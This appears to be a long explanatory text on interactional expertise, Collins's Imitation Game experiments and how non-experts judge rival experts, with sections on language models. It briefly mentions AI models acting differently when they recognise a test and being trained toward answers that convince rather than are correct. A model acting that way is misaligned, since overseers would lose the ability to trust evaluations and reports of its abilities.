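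Collins later asked two physicists from another university, one specialising in theoretical optical physics and the other in particle physics, to mark the same answers. One had a gap of 7 points, almost as wide as the practitioners', and the other had a gap of 1. Collins finds that, on average, they separated experts from non-experts about as poorly as the ordinary social scientists did. But the physicist with the 7-point gap was also the only marker to put Collins clearly among the outsiders, with 19 against 25 for the gravitational-wave physicists. Collins finds this puzzling and suggests that the style of the answers may have played a part. If it did, style could have influenced the other markers too, and a wide gap would not always mean that the marker had understood the physics.

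The most awkward result for Collins is that he marked his own answers above those of the gravitational-wave physicists, 28 to 23, while the practitioners had marked him below their colleagues, 25 to 27. He did the marking four months after writing his answers and recognised only two of them, so this was not simple favouritism. He says that anyone will tend to agree with answers that express their own beliefs, and estimates that he overmarked himself by two or three points.

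He then looked into why he had marked the physicists so low. He had been careless in one case, and in two others he had not understood the answer because he had lost touch with the field. He investigated the question about underground detectors most thoroughly, because he was sure that he was right and the physicists were wrong.

They disagreed about gravity gradients, small changes in the gravitational pull on a detector's mirrors when nearby matter moves. Collins believed that the main cause was wind changing the density of the air, and that a fairly shallow tunnel would reduce the effect. The physicists had accepted this view about ten years earlier, when he was spending much of his time with them. They had since found that the air had little effect and that the serious problem was tiny ripples in the ground from seismic noise, which a detector can escape only at much greater depth. After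 many inquiries, Collins accepted that he had missed the change in their view.

Collins remained just as sure of himself as his knowledge went out of date. He marked down correct answers as confidently as he had marked the questions he judged well. He says a short conversation would have brought him up to date on all the technical points. That may be true, but someone who doesn't know that opinion has shifted has no reason to start that conversation. Collins had a reason because the physicists disagreed with him, and he found out why. A fluent outsider who thinks all the practitioners have made the same mistake should probably suspect their own knowledge first.

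These results come from very few people. The practitioners' column averages four markers' scores for three colleagues, and Collins does not report how much the individual totals varied, so the difference between 25 and 27 may not mean anything. Collins also organised the test, took it, marked it, investigated the disputed answers and wrote up the results. His admission that he was wrong about gravity gradients makes the account more believable, but the explanations of the other odd scores are still his own interpretations. The large differences, such as his 25 against the astronomers' 19, are more convincing than the small ones, and the test would be worth repeating with a different outsider and a different organiser.

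### Is it fair to ban the mathematics?

Leaving mathematics out of the test removes the quickest way to expose a sociologist. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of the book in which Collins and Evans set out their theory, treats this as a serious flaw. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists do not do mathematics in meetings or while refereeing papers, and that many hardly need it at all. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who replied that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also complained that Collins and Evans were generalising from a single case. A physicist from another field, the reviewer argued, would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test, because experience of doing physics and handling data ought to count for more than knowing which issues the specialists think important.

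The 2015 results are relevant to that argument but don't settle it. Collins answered the questions better than three astronomers did, and he separated the groups more sharply than either of the two physicists from another university did. But the questions did not require anyone to check a derivation or reanalyse data, tasks the reviewer would expect a physicist to do better. The choice of referee probably depends on what is most likely to be wrong with the paper. A physicist from another field might find an algebra mistake that Collins could not find, while Collins might notice that the author had overlooked a source of noise that everyone in the paper's own field worries about.

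The game tests the judges as well as the pretender. Segersven and Henttonen say that judges catch a pretender when their ability to think of telling questions exceeds the pretender's fluency. A pretender may therefore pass because the judge was weak. The judge must also be able to recognise a good answer. The physicists who marked Collins could do that, but the game has no suitable judge for a question that no practitioner can answer.

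### Do fluent language models have interactional expertise?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, converse fluently without having lived among the people they sound like, which makes it more pressing to decide what passing an Imitation Game shows. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a test by Jones and Bergen in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when its instructions gave it a persona.

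Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish because models have much less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In May 2026, 36 judges each questioned a person and the model. The model had written its own instructions for playing a Finn, and the researchers told it the length of the human's answer so it could match it. The judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, which gives a ratio (right minus wrong, divided by the total) of 0.03.

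Colloquial Finnish misled many of the judges. In 23 rounds, they cited it as evidence that a respondent was human, and they were right in 2 of those rounds and wrong in 15. When people try to pass as members of a group, language has usually been the most reliable clue, because outsiders make mistakes with local ways of speaking. But the language model used slang fluently, which made judges more likely to choose it as the human. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or tested for known limitations of language models.

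Those judges were trying to identify an ordinary Finn, which is a different task from recognising a specialist. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) had rock climbers question the older ChatGPT-4 in a pilot study. The model passed as a climber in several areas of conversation but failed on bodily experience. According to Segersven and Henttonen, it could use the slang and state the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

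In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) had two physicists mark ChatGPT 5.1's answers to eleven basic questions, six on gravitational waves and five on a constant of atomic physics. The marks ranged from 6 to 10 out of 10. The team had also prepared versions of the model that relied on papers from the fringes of physics. Their answers were also fluent and detailed, but none got more than 2. Collins and colleagues say that the non-physicists on their team could not have told the good answers from the bad without the physicists' help, but they did not report a test of this claim. Taken literally, it includes Collins, which is hard to reconcile with his marking in 2015.

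The models did less well when Collins gave them a prompt containing errors. He told several of them that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked for a journal article about it. Only one or two responses noted that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none noted that LIGO could not have detected such a pair because the signal's frequency would be too low. Many people would also write the article as asked, and one prompt is weak evidence about whether later models would identify such errors.

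Collins's theory holds that people can learn to understand a practice through language, which raises the question of whether language models can too. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that these models come much closer to human socialisation than earlier AI did, but denies that learning from the internet is the same thing. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) add that the models learn mainly from written text, while scientists work out much of what is new or doubtful in conversation, within groups that do not admit the models. They can imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did, but say that an apprenticeship in physics as a whole would still be missing "in the LLMs and Collins alike".

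In *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* (2026), Collins, Thorne, Newbury and Evans sort language models' failures into 13 kinds, which they trace mainly to where the models get their information. One group is failures of reflexivity, by which Collins and Thorne mean checking how much one knows before making a claim. People fail at this too, as Collins did when he gave his own answers high marks in 2015.

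If passing the game is enough, ChatGPT 5.2 talked like an ordinary Finn well enough to have the equivalent of interactional expertise in being one. But Collins and Evans have always said that a speaker must learn the language among the people who use it, and on Collins's account no current model qualifies. Someone who has to rely on a model's judgement may care how it learned only because this suggests where it will go wrong, most likely on matters that specialists have discussed but not yet written about. A more direct test would repeat the marking half of the 2015 experiment by giving a model a new set of shuffled answers and checking whether it marks them as practitioners do.

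## Which technical judgements an interactional expert can make

In the 2015 test, Collins marked answers to physics questions roughly as practitioners did, but marking short answers is fairly easy. An outsider fluent in a field may also have to decide whether to believe a new result, fund a proposal or side with one engineer against another.

Collins and Evans use the term meta-expertise for any ability that people use to judge experts or their claims, and divide it into two families. In the first, the judge applies some knowledge of the subject. In the second, the judge uses an understanding of people and institutions to decide whom to believe, and from that what is true. Their 2007 scheme had five kinds of meta-expertise. Later work with the sociologist Martin Weinel added two more to the second family, domain-specific discrimination and sociological discrimination.

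| Kind of judgement | What the judge must know | What it can decide | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical family** | | | |
| Connoisseurship | What good work looks like, from using or commissioning it | Whether a finished product is good | Faults that do not show |
| Downward discrimination | More than the person making the claim, which may still be little | Whether a claim is too ignorant to pursue | Claims by people who know more than the judge |
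| Referred expertise | How similar work goes in another field | How to run a project, and which promises to discount | Differences between the fields that the judge has not learned |
| **Social family** | | | |
| Ubiquitous discrimination | How people in one's own society behave | Whether a person seems honest or a story is socially possible | Honest people who make a bad impression, and plausible frauds |
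| Local discrimination | How a particular institution has behaved before | Whether to accept its assurances | Technical questions that its past conduct does not bear on |
| Domain-specific discrimination | Reputations inside the field | Which colleagues and papers to take seriously | Cases where the whole field is wrong, or the judge has lost touch |
| Sociological discrimination | How scientific communities work, and something about this one | Whether a public controversy is still alive among specialists | Controversies that really are still alive |

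An architect who has never laid a tile can tell whether a tiler has done a good job on a kitchen wall. Collins and colleagues later extended this kind of connoisseurship to people who use cars and computers, because users' preferences partly determine whether those products are well designed. Public preferences have no bearing on whether a detector has picked up a real signal.

Their example of downward discrimination is a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers to develop them. It takes very little scientific knowledge to see the mistake. Specialists probably make judgements like this whenever they dismiss a claim outside their own field.

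Referred expertise is what a physicist from another specialism brings to running a telescope project. In 2016 Collins and colleagues divided it into two kinds. The first is technical knowledge, and someone who applies it from high-energy physics to gravitational-wave physics also needs interactional expertise in the new field. The second is familiarity with how scientists talk. A manager who has often heard scientists insist that their own approach is simple and ready, and that their rivals' will never work, knows when to discount such claims in any field. This is knowledge of scientists more than of science, so it fits rather badly in the technical family.

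On the social side, everyone has some ubiquitous discrimination, which Collins and Evans mostly distrust, though they think it works for the Moon landings. Physical scientists tend to justify their belief in the landings by mentioning the dust or the astronauts' high leaps, which a determined faker could have staged. The Soviet Union had every reason to expose a fake and never did, which is more convincing.

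Local discrimination draws on closer acquaintance. People who lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant in Cumbria doubted its reassurances because its spokespeople had not been fully open in the past. This gave them reason for caution but no knowledge of radiation. Whistle-blowers can use local knowledge to greater effect, since evidence that someone broke the rules of a test can remove its results from the technical discussion.

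### Does technical judgement work only downward?

In the 2007 scheme, as *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* summarises it, people can use technical understanding to judge only people with less expertise, but can use social understanding to judge anyone. The limit on technical understanding is plausible. When a physicist and a student disagree about a calculation, the physicist has good reason to think the student has made a mistake. The student has much less reason to think the physicist has, because the student may have missed something without realising it. Collins was in the student's position in 2015, when he marked the physicists down over gravity gradients.

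Taken strictly, the claim leaves an interactional expert with only social judgement when the other person knows more. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) put policy makers in that position in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for the Australian parliament, where they hold that people without the relevant technical expertise can judge only who to believe, not what to believe. But an interactional expert has technical understanding, and it would be odd if ten years among physicists gave someone only a better sense of whom to trust.

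The architect is an awkward case for the strict version because the architect judges the tiler's work despite knowing less about tiling, drawing on experience of how people judge such work. The architect can do this because the wall is finished and open to inspection, but would be much worse at predicting whether a new adhesive will hold for twenty years.

The point in dispute also matters, because nobody in a large field knows more than everyone else about all of it. Collins, for example, could correct LIGO's project manager about stray light in a Japanese detector because he had talked to someone who worked there and the manager had not.

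A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. People can use their technical understanding to judge the parts of an expert's case that they follow, however much more the expert knows. This is more useful for finding faults than for giving approval. An argument fails if it depends on a step that the judge can see is wrong, but a judge who finds nothing wrong has checked only the steps they could follow, and the others may contain errors. An apparent fault may also not be a real one, as with the journalist's objection to the surgeon.

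A reviewer of Collins and Evans's book complained in American Scientist (2008) that their scheme does not show a juror or a patient which experts to trust, how much interactional expertise would be adequate, or even which fields are relevant. In the thousands of lawsuits over whether Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, caused birth defects, judges had to choose among epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and pooled reanalysis of earlier studies. Fluency in one of these would not have enabled them to decide how much weight to give the others.

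In their 2016 paper, Collins and colleagues treat deciding which fields are relevant to a problem as a technical judgement that experts can get wrong. After Chernobyl, government scientists treated the contamination of the Cumbrian fells as a problem about radioactive isotopes, soil and vegetation, and so left out the sheep farmers. Collins and colleagues want practitioners to make such choices together with social scientists who understand expertise. This may be good advice, but it would give a role to social scientists like themselves.

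### Reviewers, committees and managers

Collins and Evans argue that peer review and the assessment of grant applications would be impossible without interactional expertise, but they do not measure how well reviewers do the job. The notes on the 2007 scheme give peer review as an example of downward discrimination, which does not easily fit a referee who knows less than the author about the technique in the paper. In 2016 Collins and colleagues were still unsure how to classify reviewers and committee members, who seem to be mainly interactional experts but plainly contribute to the field.

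*A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) describes a referee's report on a physics paper that Luis Reyes-Galindo co-wrote before he became a sociologist. The paper needed a precise definition of the pressure that sound exerts on a surface, and he and his co-authors took one from a 1978 article. The article had appeared in a highly ranked acoustics journal, other researchers had cited it often, and the senior co-author, who had published several papers on acoustics, approved the choice. The referee objected that the article dealt with a "silly polemic" from the 1970s, which had grown out of a misunderstanding, and that citing it might restart the argument. The co-authors replaced the reference, and the journal accepted the paper three days later.

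The referee needed physics to recognise the misunderstanding and knowledge of the field's history to worry about reviving it. The senior co-author knew the physics but apparently not the history. A referee from outside the field would probably have let the reference stand, because it passed every test an outsider could apply. Collins and colleagues admit that their evidence for the article's bad reputation is one referee's opinion.

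A grant committee has less content to judge because the work has not been done yet. Its members can ask whether a proposal makes sense and whether someone has already tried it and failed. But whether the proposal can be carried out depends largely on the applicants, so the committee has to rely more on judging people.

Managers of large projects can make technical judgements about work they don't do themselves. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins 2018) gives the example of Barish, whose decisions at LIGO had to convince scientists on technical grounds although he did no hands-on work on the apparatus. Sanders, his project manager, agreed that interactional expertise was central to his own role and explained why in a 2007 article with Collins. A manager also deals with the same people for years and can learn whose estimates to believe, while a referee may see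 only one manuscript.

Sanders's agreement is useful evidence, but he was describing his own job to a co-author who had invented the term. LIGO's managers were also physicists, and Collins and Evans say it is unclear whether to count such managers as outsiders with interactional expertise or as practitioners drawing on experience from another field. If that experience helps make them good at the job, their success is weaker evidence of what someone who had never practised any science could do.

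### The paper that nobody had read

Joseph Weber founded the field of gravitational-wave detection, but by about 1975 most of his colleagues had stopped believing that he had detected anything. His 1996 paper on gamma-ray bursts could have won him a Nobel Prize if it had been right. In the late 1990s, Collins asked others in the field what they thought of it and found that he was the only person who had read it.

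The physicists had judged the paper by judging its author. This is domain-specific discrimination, and Collins thinks science could not manage without it. When two experiments disagree, each side can say that the other did the work badly. Nobody can use the correct result to check who was competent, because that result is what they disagree about, so scientists have to decide partly by whom they trust. Collins once listed the considerations that gravitational-wave physicists mentioned when they assessed colleagues' results. They included honesty, a history of failures, presentation style, nationality and the prestige of a university. Some of these sound like lessons from experience and others like prejudice, and the list does not show how often they led to the right answer.

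In 2015 Collins and Reyes-Galindo asked Paul Ginsparg, the founder of the physics preprint server arXiv, to run Weber's paper through the server's automatic filters. One filter compares a paper's technical vocabulary with that of existing research communities. Ginsparg and his colleagues meant it only to sort papers by subject, but according to *Automating the Horae* (2016), it also picked up fringe papers because their vocabulary did not fit any subject. A second filter examines style by looking at how authors use the most common words. The filters worked well on ordinary submissions. In the year to July 2015, human moderators rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions, and the filters had flagged 88% of the rejected papers they could process.

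The filters did not flag Weber's paper, even though it was nearly twenty years old and its style might have dated, or the 1978 acoustics article. They also did not flag a 1989 paper that reported signals in two detectors, one of them Weber's, around the time astronomers saw a supernova. On the accepted theory of the detectors' sensitivity, the supernova would have had to turn 2,400 times the mass of the sun into energy to produce those signals.

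Counting citations would not have helped an outsider much. By August 2015 Weber's paper had eight citations, three by Collins and one by Weber's wife. But plenty of respectable papers get few citations or none. The acoustics article had 93, and the retracted paper that set off the MMR vaccine scare had more than 2,000.

Collins and Reyes-Galindo chose papers that they expected to look respectable, so the test shows that such papers exist but not how common they are. An outsider might also have found a clue in the journal that published both the Weber paper and the supernova paper. Gravitational-wave physicists do not think highly of it, though its reputation is not so bad that anyone could dismiss everything in it. The insiders judged credibility rather than truth, and Collins and colleagues say explicitly that they are not judging whether Weber's claims were correct.

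Language models have much more information to use than those filters did. Collins and colleagues argued in 2026 that the models still lack the experience that teaches scientists what not to read, and that they mostly give orthodox answers because orthodox views dominate online writing about technical subjects. That should help with topics that specialists write about often, but it may not help much with an idea they no longer bother to answer, because its supporters may be the only people still writing about it.

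Collins has since lost much of his ability to make these judgements. When LIGO made its first detection in September 2015, he saved 104 of the emails that physicists exchanged on the first Monday and Tuesday. They came from 45 people, and Collins roughly knew only 20. He reckons he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He told one scientist that he found an argument very weird. The scientist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins feels this loss more than the gaps in his technical knowledge, because it takes years to learn the competence and biases of a whole community.

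### AZT and cold fusion

In 1999 the South African government was refusing to give the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, although doctors elsewhere had used it for years to protect babies from infection. President Thabo Mbeki told the second chamber of parliament that there was a large scientific literature on the drug's dangers, and he urged members to read it for themselves on the internet. The papers were real, and some of their authors had once been leaders in the field, but specialists no longer took the papers seriously. Collins and colleagues cite an estimate that the policy led to 10,000 avoidable deaths.

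In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) start their programme from the problem that politicians often have to act before scientists agree. Mbeki's position was easier, because the specialists had already agreed. Weinel later showed how an outsider could have learned this. A search of medical databases found one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s arguing that the risks of AZT outweighed its benefits, and hundreds that mentioned risks but said the benefits were greater when the aim was to protect babies. The dissenting paper relied mostly on research from the 1980s and early 1990s, and the reviews of AZT's safety published in 2000 ignored it.

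These checks need hardly any pharmacology, which makes AZT a more hopeful case for outsiders than Weber's paper. Outsiders could also compare the dissenting AZT paper with a large published literature, whereas hardly anyone had written about Weber's. Collins and colleagues still think that sociological discrimination takes at least some interactional expertise in the field. They say a social scientist who knew HIV research in the late 1990s could have told that Mbeki was misrepresenting the specialists' view. That is plausible, but Weinel worked it out years afterwards, and a sociologist in 1999 might have been less sure.

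Credentials would have misled novices about cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society with an enviable record, and he went on believing in the effect after most scientists had given up on it. His credentials, which Goldman includes among the evidence a novice can use, or his past successes would have given a novice good reason to side with him. Collins and Evans say that by the end of the 1990s anyone who followed the news could see that scientists had tried cold fusion and abandoned it. A scientist from another planet, with only the published papers, would have found the question much harder.

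Similarly, Linus Pauling had won two Nobel Prizes, but very few specialists accepted his later claims that large doses of vitamin C could cure cancer. The 2007 scheme ranks experience above credentials and track record as a sign of expertise, but Pauling, Fleischmann and Weber all had plenty of experience. They stood out because other specialists had stopped believing them, and a person could know that without understanding why.

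This kind of knowledge is only as reliable as the specialists it comes from. Collins defines an expert as someone who has been socialised into an expert community, and says that such a person can be wrong. His definition covers astrologers as well as astronomers. Knowing which astrologers other astrologers respect doesn't help anyone predict the future, so anyone who relies on a community's opinion needs a separate reason to think that the community tends to be right.

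In 1992 Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress that, according to his new theory, cheap detectors like his own were far more sensitive than physicists believed, so expensive interferometers would be a waste of money. Physicists were not persuaded, but a member of Congress could not have checked the theory. Collins concludes that in a democracy, people who control public money have to follow the mainstream scientific institutions when they cannot check a claim themselves. Here that would have been the right choice, since LIGO's interferometers detected gravitational waves in 2015.

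### Why Collins claimed no say in the physics

Collins did not think his expertise entitled him to a say in gravitational-wave physics. Collins and Evans describe his reasons as sociological rather than epistemological, meaning that they concerned his position more than his knowledge. Barish was responsible for the decision, however well Collins had argued about noise. Scientists in that position have already allowed for their doubts and accept that they may be wrong, and Collins thought the decisions should stay with them. He wanted his book to affect how people think about scientific judgement without changing how physicists make it.

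Collins imagined one exception, in which strong gravitational waves caused cancer in people who lived near power lines. The public would then have a stake in whether such waves exist, and he suspected that interactional experts should carry more weight than they do in pure physics. They might, for instance, draw attention to doubts that the physicists had set aside. Collins and Evans add that the physicists should not change their minds about whether the waves exist, but should report the remaining uncertainty differently to people who have to decide about public safety.

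He distinguishes being able to judge from being entitled to decide. The distinction seems sensible as a rule for a guest in someone else's field, and it explains why Barish and Sanders, who were accountable for the project, could make decisions that Collins could not. It is less helpful to a patient or a funder, who has to decide even if they know very little.

Collins's reasons may also slightly overstate his knowledge. He later tried to use the physics he had learned to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, and ended up in another heated argument with the physicists. Collins and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. In the argument with Barish he had drawn on doubts that other physicists already held, but this time he relied on his own reasoning. One failed attempt cannot establish a general limit, but together with his mistake about gravity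 gradients, it suggests that interactional experts are more likely to be right when they press an objection that some practitioners share than when they come up with one of their own.

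## Choosing between rival experts by their arguments, credentials and motives

Collins could judge gravitational-wave physicists partly because he had spent years learning to talk as they do. Most people who have to choose between experts lack that preparation. Goldman calls their situation the novice/two-expert problem. Two apparent experts give incompatible answers to a question, and a novice needs a good reason to trust one more than the other on that question. The novice may not even know whether either is a real expert.

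Scientists who assess one another have an easier task, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. A scientist can calibrate a colleague directly, by comparing the colleague's claims with the scientist's own opinions about the subject, or indirectly, by asking other people whom the scientist has already calibrated. Both methods start from opinions about the subject, and a novice has none to start from. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use instead:

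1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including the appraisals behind formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently, and a track record is useful only if the novice can check whether the expert's past answers were right. Arguments, credentials and motives are often easier to find out about, but they can be just as hard to interpret.

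### Following an argument and watching one

Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument esoteric if a given novice cannot check whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. A statement may be esoteric because it uses words the novice has never learned. It may also be esoteric even though the novice understands it, such as a surgeon's remark that the tissue is too weak to hold a stitch. Goldman presumes that much of any expert's argument is esoteric.

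A novice can still gain direct justification from an argument by accepting its premises and seeing that they support the conclusion, or indirect justification by watching how the experts argue and inferring which of them knows more.

Suppose that the patient with the leaking heart valve is 50. Dr Allen wants to repair the valve. Dr Burke wants to replace it with one made of animal tissue, and says that this will spare the patient another operation later. Both surgeons agree that such valves last about 15 years. The patient can work out that the new valve would probably wear out at about 65, so Burke's reason is a bad one for anyone who hopes to live much longer than that. This is direct justification, although the patient relies on the surgeons for the figure of 15 years. The calculation removes one reason for replacement but does not show that a repair would last any longer.

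Burke then objects that Allen looked only at a scan taken at rest, and that the leak gets worse during exercise. Allen answers that she repeated the scan while the patient pedalled an exercise bike, and found hardly any difference. Burke repeats that the leak gets worse during exercise. The patient remembers the bike, so that part of Allen's answer is exoteric. Whether the second scan measured the right thing is esoteric. But the patient can see that Allen answered Burke's objection and that Burke had no reply to her answer.

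Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. To use it, the patient has to infer that Allen argued better because she knows more about the question, and that the surgeon who knows more is more likely to be right. The first inference is usually weaker, because Burke may know just as much but argue badly, or may think the exercise scan is too crude to be worth discussing.

### When people pay for a good performance

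Goldman distinguishes dialectical superiority from debating skill, but a novice cannot always tell them apart. Quick, smooth replies may suggest that an expert has met the objections before or has been well coached as a witness. Goldman cites a 1998 article on scientific testimony in court by the legal scholar Scott Brewer. Brewer warned that demeanour is an especially untrustworthy guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the days of the sophists and still is in adversarial legal systems.

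A confident manner is useful evidence only if competent people produce it more easily than incompetent people do. If lawyers choose witnesses partly for the impression they make, and then rehearse them, a juror who is impressed has mostly learned that one side prepared well. Jurors also have few ways to look further. *Psychological Insights for Judging Expertise and Implications for Adversarial Legal Contexts*, a review of research on this problem, lists several obstacles, including procedural rules that limit the scrutiny of expert evidence, the gap in knowledge, and the difficulty of explaining expert methods clearly.

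Harris (2024) argues in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility* that debate may even favour the worse side, using the example of a scientist debating someone who believes the Earth is flat. The flat-Earther needs plausible-sounding replies to only a few well-known arguments, while the scientist faces an unlimited supply of bad arguments and cannot prepare for all of them. Even if the scientist prepares for the popular ones, the flat-Earther can respond to each reply by inventing something new. Harris adds that in written exchanges, people can use language models to produce refutations that look credible.

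This weakens the patient's evidence against Burke. If Burke could have answered any objection convincingly, the lack of a reply would show only that Burke had not bothered. Indirect justification is probably most reliable when the experts are not trying to persuade the person who will choose between them, as when a patient overhears two surgeons discussing a scan. Overseers of AI systems are seldom in that position, because developers often train the systems on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards convincing answers as well as correct ones.

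The philosopher David Matheson suggested that novices also look for humility and open-mindedness, such as a willingness to consider opposing views and admit past mistakes. Harris thinks these signs will often mislead them. People with no real expertise can pretend to consider every side, while experts may be curt about objections they dealt with years ago. Experts who tried harder to look open-minded would either be pretending or wasting time on dead ends. The physicists who ignored Weber's 1996 paper would have looked closed-minded to almost any outsider.

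### What a credential borrows

A degree or licence records other experts' judgement in a form that a novice can use. Goldman assumes that established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that those authorities regard as fundamental. A patient who trusts a surgeon's licence is therefore relying on agreement between the surgeon and the examiners about the basics of surgery.

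Credentials are good for telling surgeons from impostors, but they are much less useful for choosing between Allen and Burke, who would both have passed the same examinations. They are also only as reliable as the examiners' knowledge. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the mental health professions had plenty of credentials but that their expertise was very much in doubt.

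Courts also rely on other experts' judgement. In 1993, in one of the Bendectin cases, the US Supreme Court listed peer review among the factors for judges to consider when deciding whether a jury may hear a scientific witness. This spares jurors some of the screening, but the witnesses judges admit may still contradict each other.

The nearest thing an AI model has to a surgeon's credentials is an evaluation by an organisation other than its developer. The evaluator can give rival models the same tasks, mark the results without a stake in which one sells, and report failures that the developer might prefer to leave out. An overseer who knows nothing about chemistry can then learn that one model answers chemistry questions more accurately than another.

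People who pass a demanding examination usually have many related abilities that it didn't test, because they all learned in roughly similar ways. A model's abilities may be distributed differently, so a high score is weaker evidence about tasks outside the test, and weaker still if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. An examiner's approval is also worth relying on only where the examiner can tell good work from bad. If no human expert can fully check a plan, an evaluator can report how the model did on work that people could check, but cannot report that an informed expert agrees with the plan.

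### Who pays, and which questions get asked

If two experts contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, a novice has a reason to prefer the other. Goldman thinks experts' interests are among the easier things for a novice to discover, and that they can distort sincere opinions as well as produce lies. He cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies.

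Suppose that 38 of 100 drugs are poor value, and that company-sponsored analyses criticise only 5 of those 38 and none of the others. Of the 95 drugs that escape criticism, 33, or about 35%, would be poor value. So if a company's analysis finds nothing against a drug, a reader should lower the estimated chance that it is poor value only from 38% to 35%. An unfavourable conclusion from the company's analysis would be much more informative.

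The calculation assumes that both kinds of sponsor studied similar drugs and that the nonprofit analyses were right. Companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs they expected to do well, in which case most of their favourable conclusions could have been correct. The percentages are a reason for a novice to be careful, but they don't show what caused the difference.

Money can also distort a debate in which every expert is honest. The tobacco industry paid for a lot of research, and Levy notes that some of it concerned real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Each of those papers could have been accurate, but the choice of questions distorted the debate. A novice who asked only whether the researchers were honest would have missed this.

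Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field. Researchers in a field that excludes certain kinds of people may fail to gather some evidence or to see why it matters. The AIDS activists, for example, had a point of view that medical researchers lacked. Researchers may also exaggerate the strength of their field's findings to outsiders because they compete with neighbouring fields for money. Either bias also weakens the novice's other evidence, because the people who award credentials and review papers are likely to share it. Critics from another field may complain, but the novice then has to judge whether the complaint is fair or whether the critics want the same money.

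A patient and a surgeon might disagree even when the surgeon's motives are good. In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett distinguishes trusting what an expert says from trusting what an expert recommends, and argues that recommendations raise further difficulties. Burke might be right about the risks of both operations but dread a failed repair more than the patient does. An overseer who approves an AI system's plan is following a recommendation, and needs to know what the system was trying to achieve as well as whether its facts were right.

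### Anderson's four checks

Goldman called his conclusions decidedly mixed. Elizabeth Anderson was much more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Citizens of a democracy have to judge policies that rest on science they cannot assess, and Anderson argued that they can do so by judging the scientists. She used global warming as her example and said anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web could easily apply her criteria to it.

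Anderson asks citizens to check four things: expertise, honesty, what she calls epistemic responsibility, and whether trustworthy experts agree. Her ranking of expertise starts with laypeople, followed by people with a science degree, people with doctorates in other fields, and outsiders with a relevant skill, such as statisticians. Above them are people with doctorates in the field, then active researchers, researchers whose work others in the field build on, and the field's leaders. To judge honesty, she tells citizens to look for conflicts of interest, plagiarism, invented data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.

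An epistemically responsible scientist submits work to peer review, shares data and answers objections. Anderson illustrates a failure to answer objections with an evolution denier who says there are no fossils intermediate between species. When a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from four-legged land animals to modern whales, the denier simply repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that the denier hasn't answered the objection.

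Anderson adds that if the denier had said two of the animals on the list were reptiles, the listener would have recognised this as the right kind of reply without knowing whether it was true. It would have been false, since both were mammals. So this check catches people who, like Burke, don't bother to answer, but it misses people who make up an answer.

The ladder has a similar weakness. Anderson puts people who opened up major new lines of research on the top rung, so Weber would have stayed there long after his colleagues stopped believing him. Her fourth check would have corrected this, but only for a citizen who could find out what his colleagues thought. Other checks are also hard for someone with a high-school education, since few schools teach pupils to detect invented data or to judge whether a survey of scientists used a fair sample.

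Johnny Brennan argued in 2020 that novices would find the criteria much harder to use than Anderson supposed. People who already hold a wrong opinion need the criteria most but are the least likely to use them correctly. They lack the knowledge to do so, and cognitive biases make them resist correction. Brennan suggested that novices should also examine themselves as they would examine an expert, and was cautiously optimistic that this would help.

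Some of that self-examination looks feasible even for a person who knows nothing about the subject. They can ask whether they would be embarrassed to change their mind, or whether they checked the credentials only of the experts they disliked. Self-examination is less likely to reveal a gap in their knowledge, as Collins's confidence about gravity gradients showed.

### Does judging experts take expertise?

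Levy makes a more radical objection, that applying such criteria well takes expertise in the field. He agrees that criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's identify real signs of reliability and that people already use them, but he thinks they fail in the disputes where novices most need help.

In such disputes both sides usually have fluent speakers with impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported campaigns that cast doubt on accepted science, and opponents of COVID vaccines cited Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Organised doubters also set up their own institutions and prizes. Brennan asked, for example, how a novice could know that William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change, was outside his field. Levy thinks the problem is worse, because climate science employs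 many physicists, so even a novice who knew that Happer was a physicist could not conclude that he lacked the relevant expertise.

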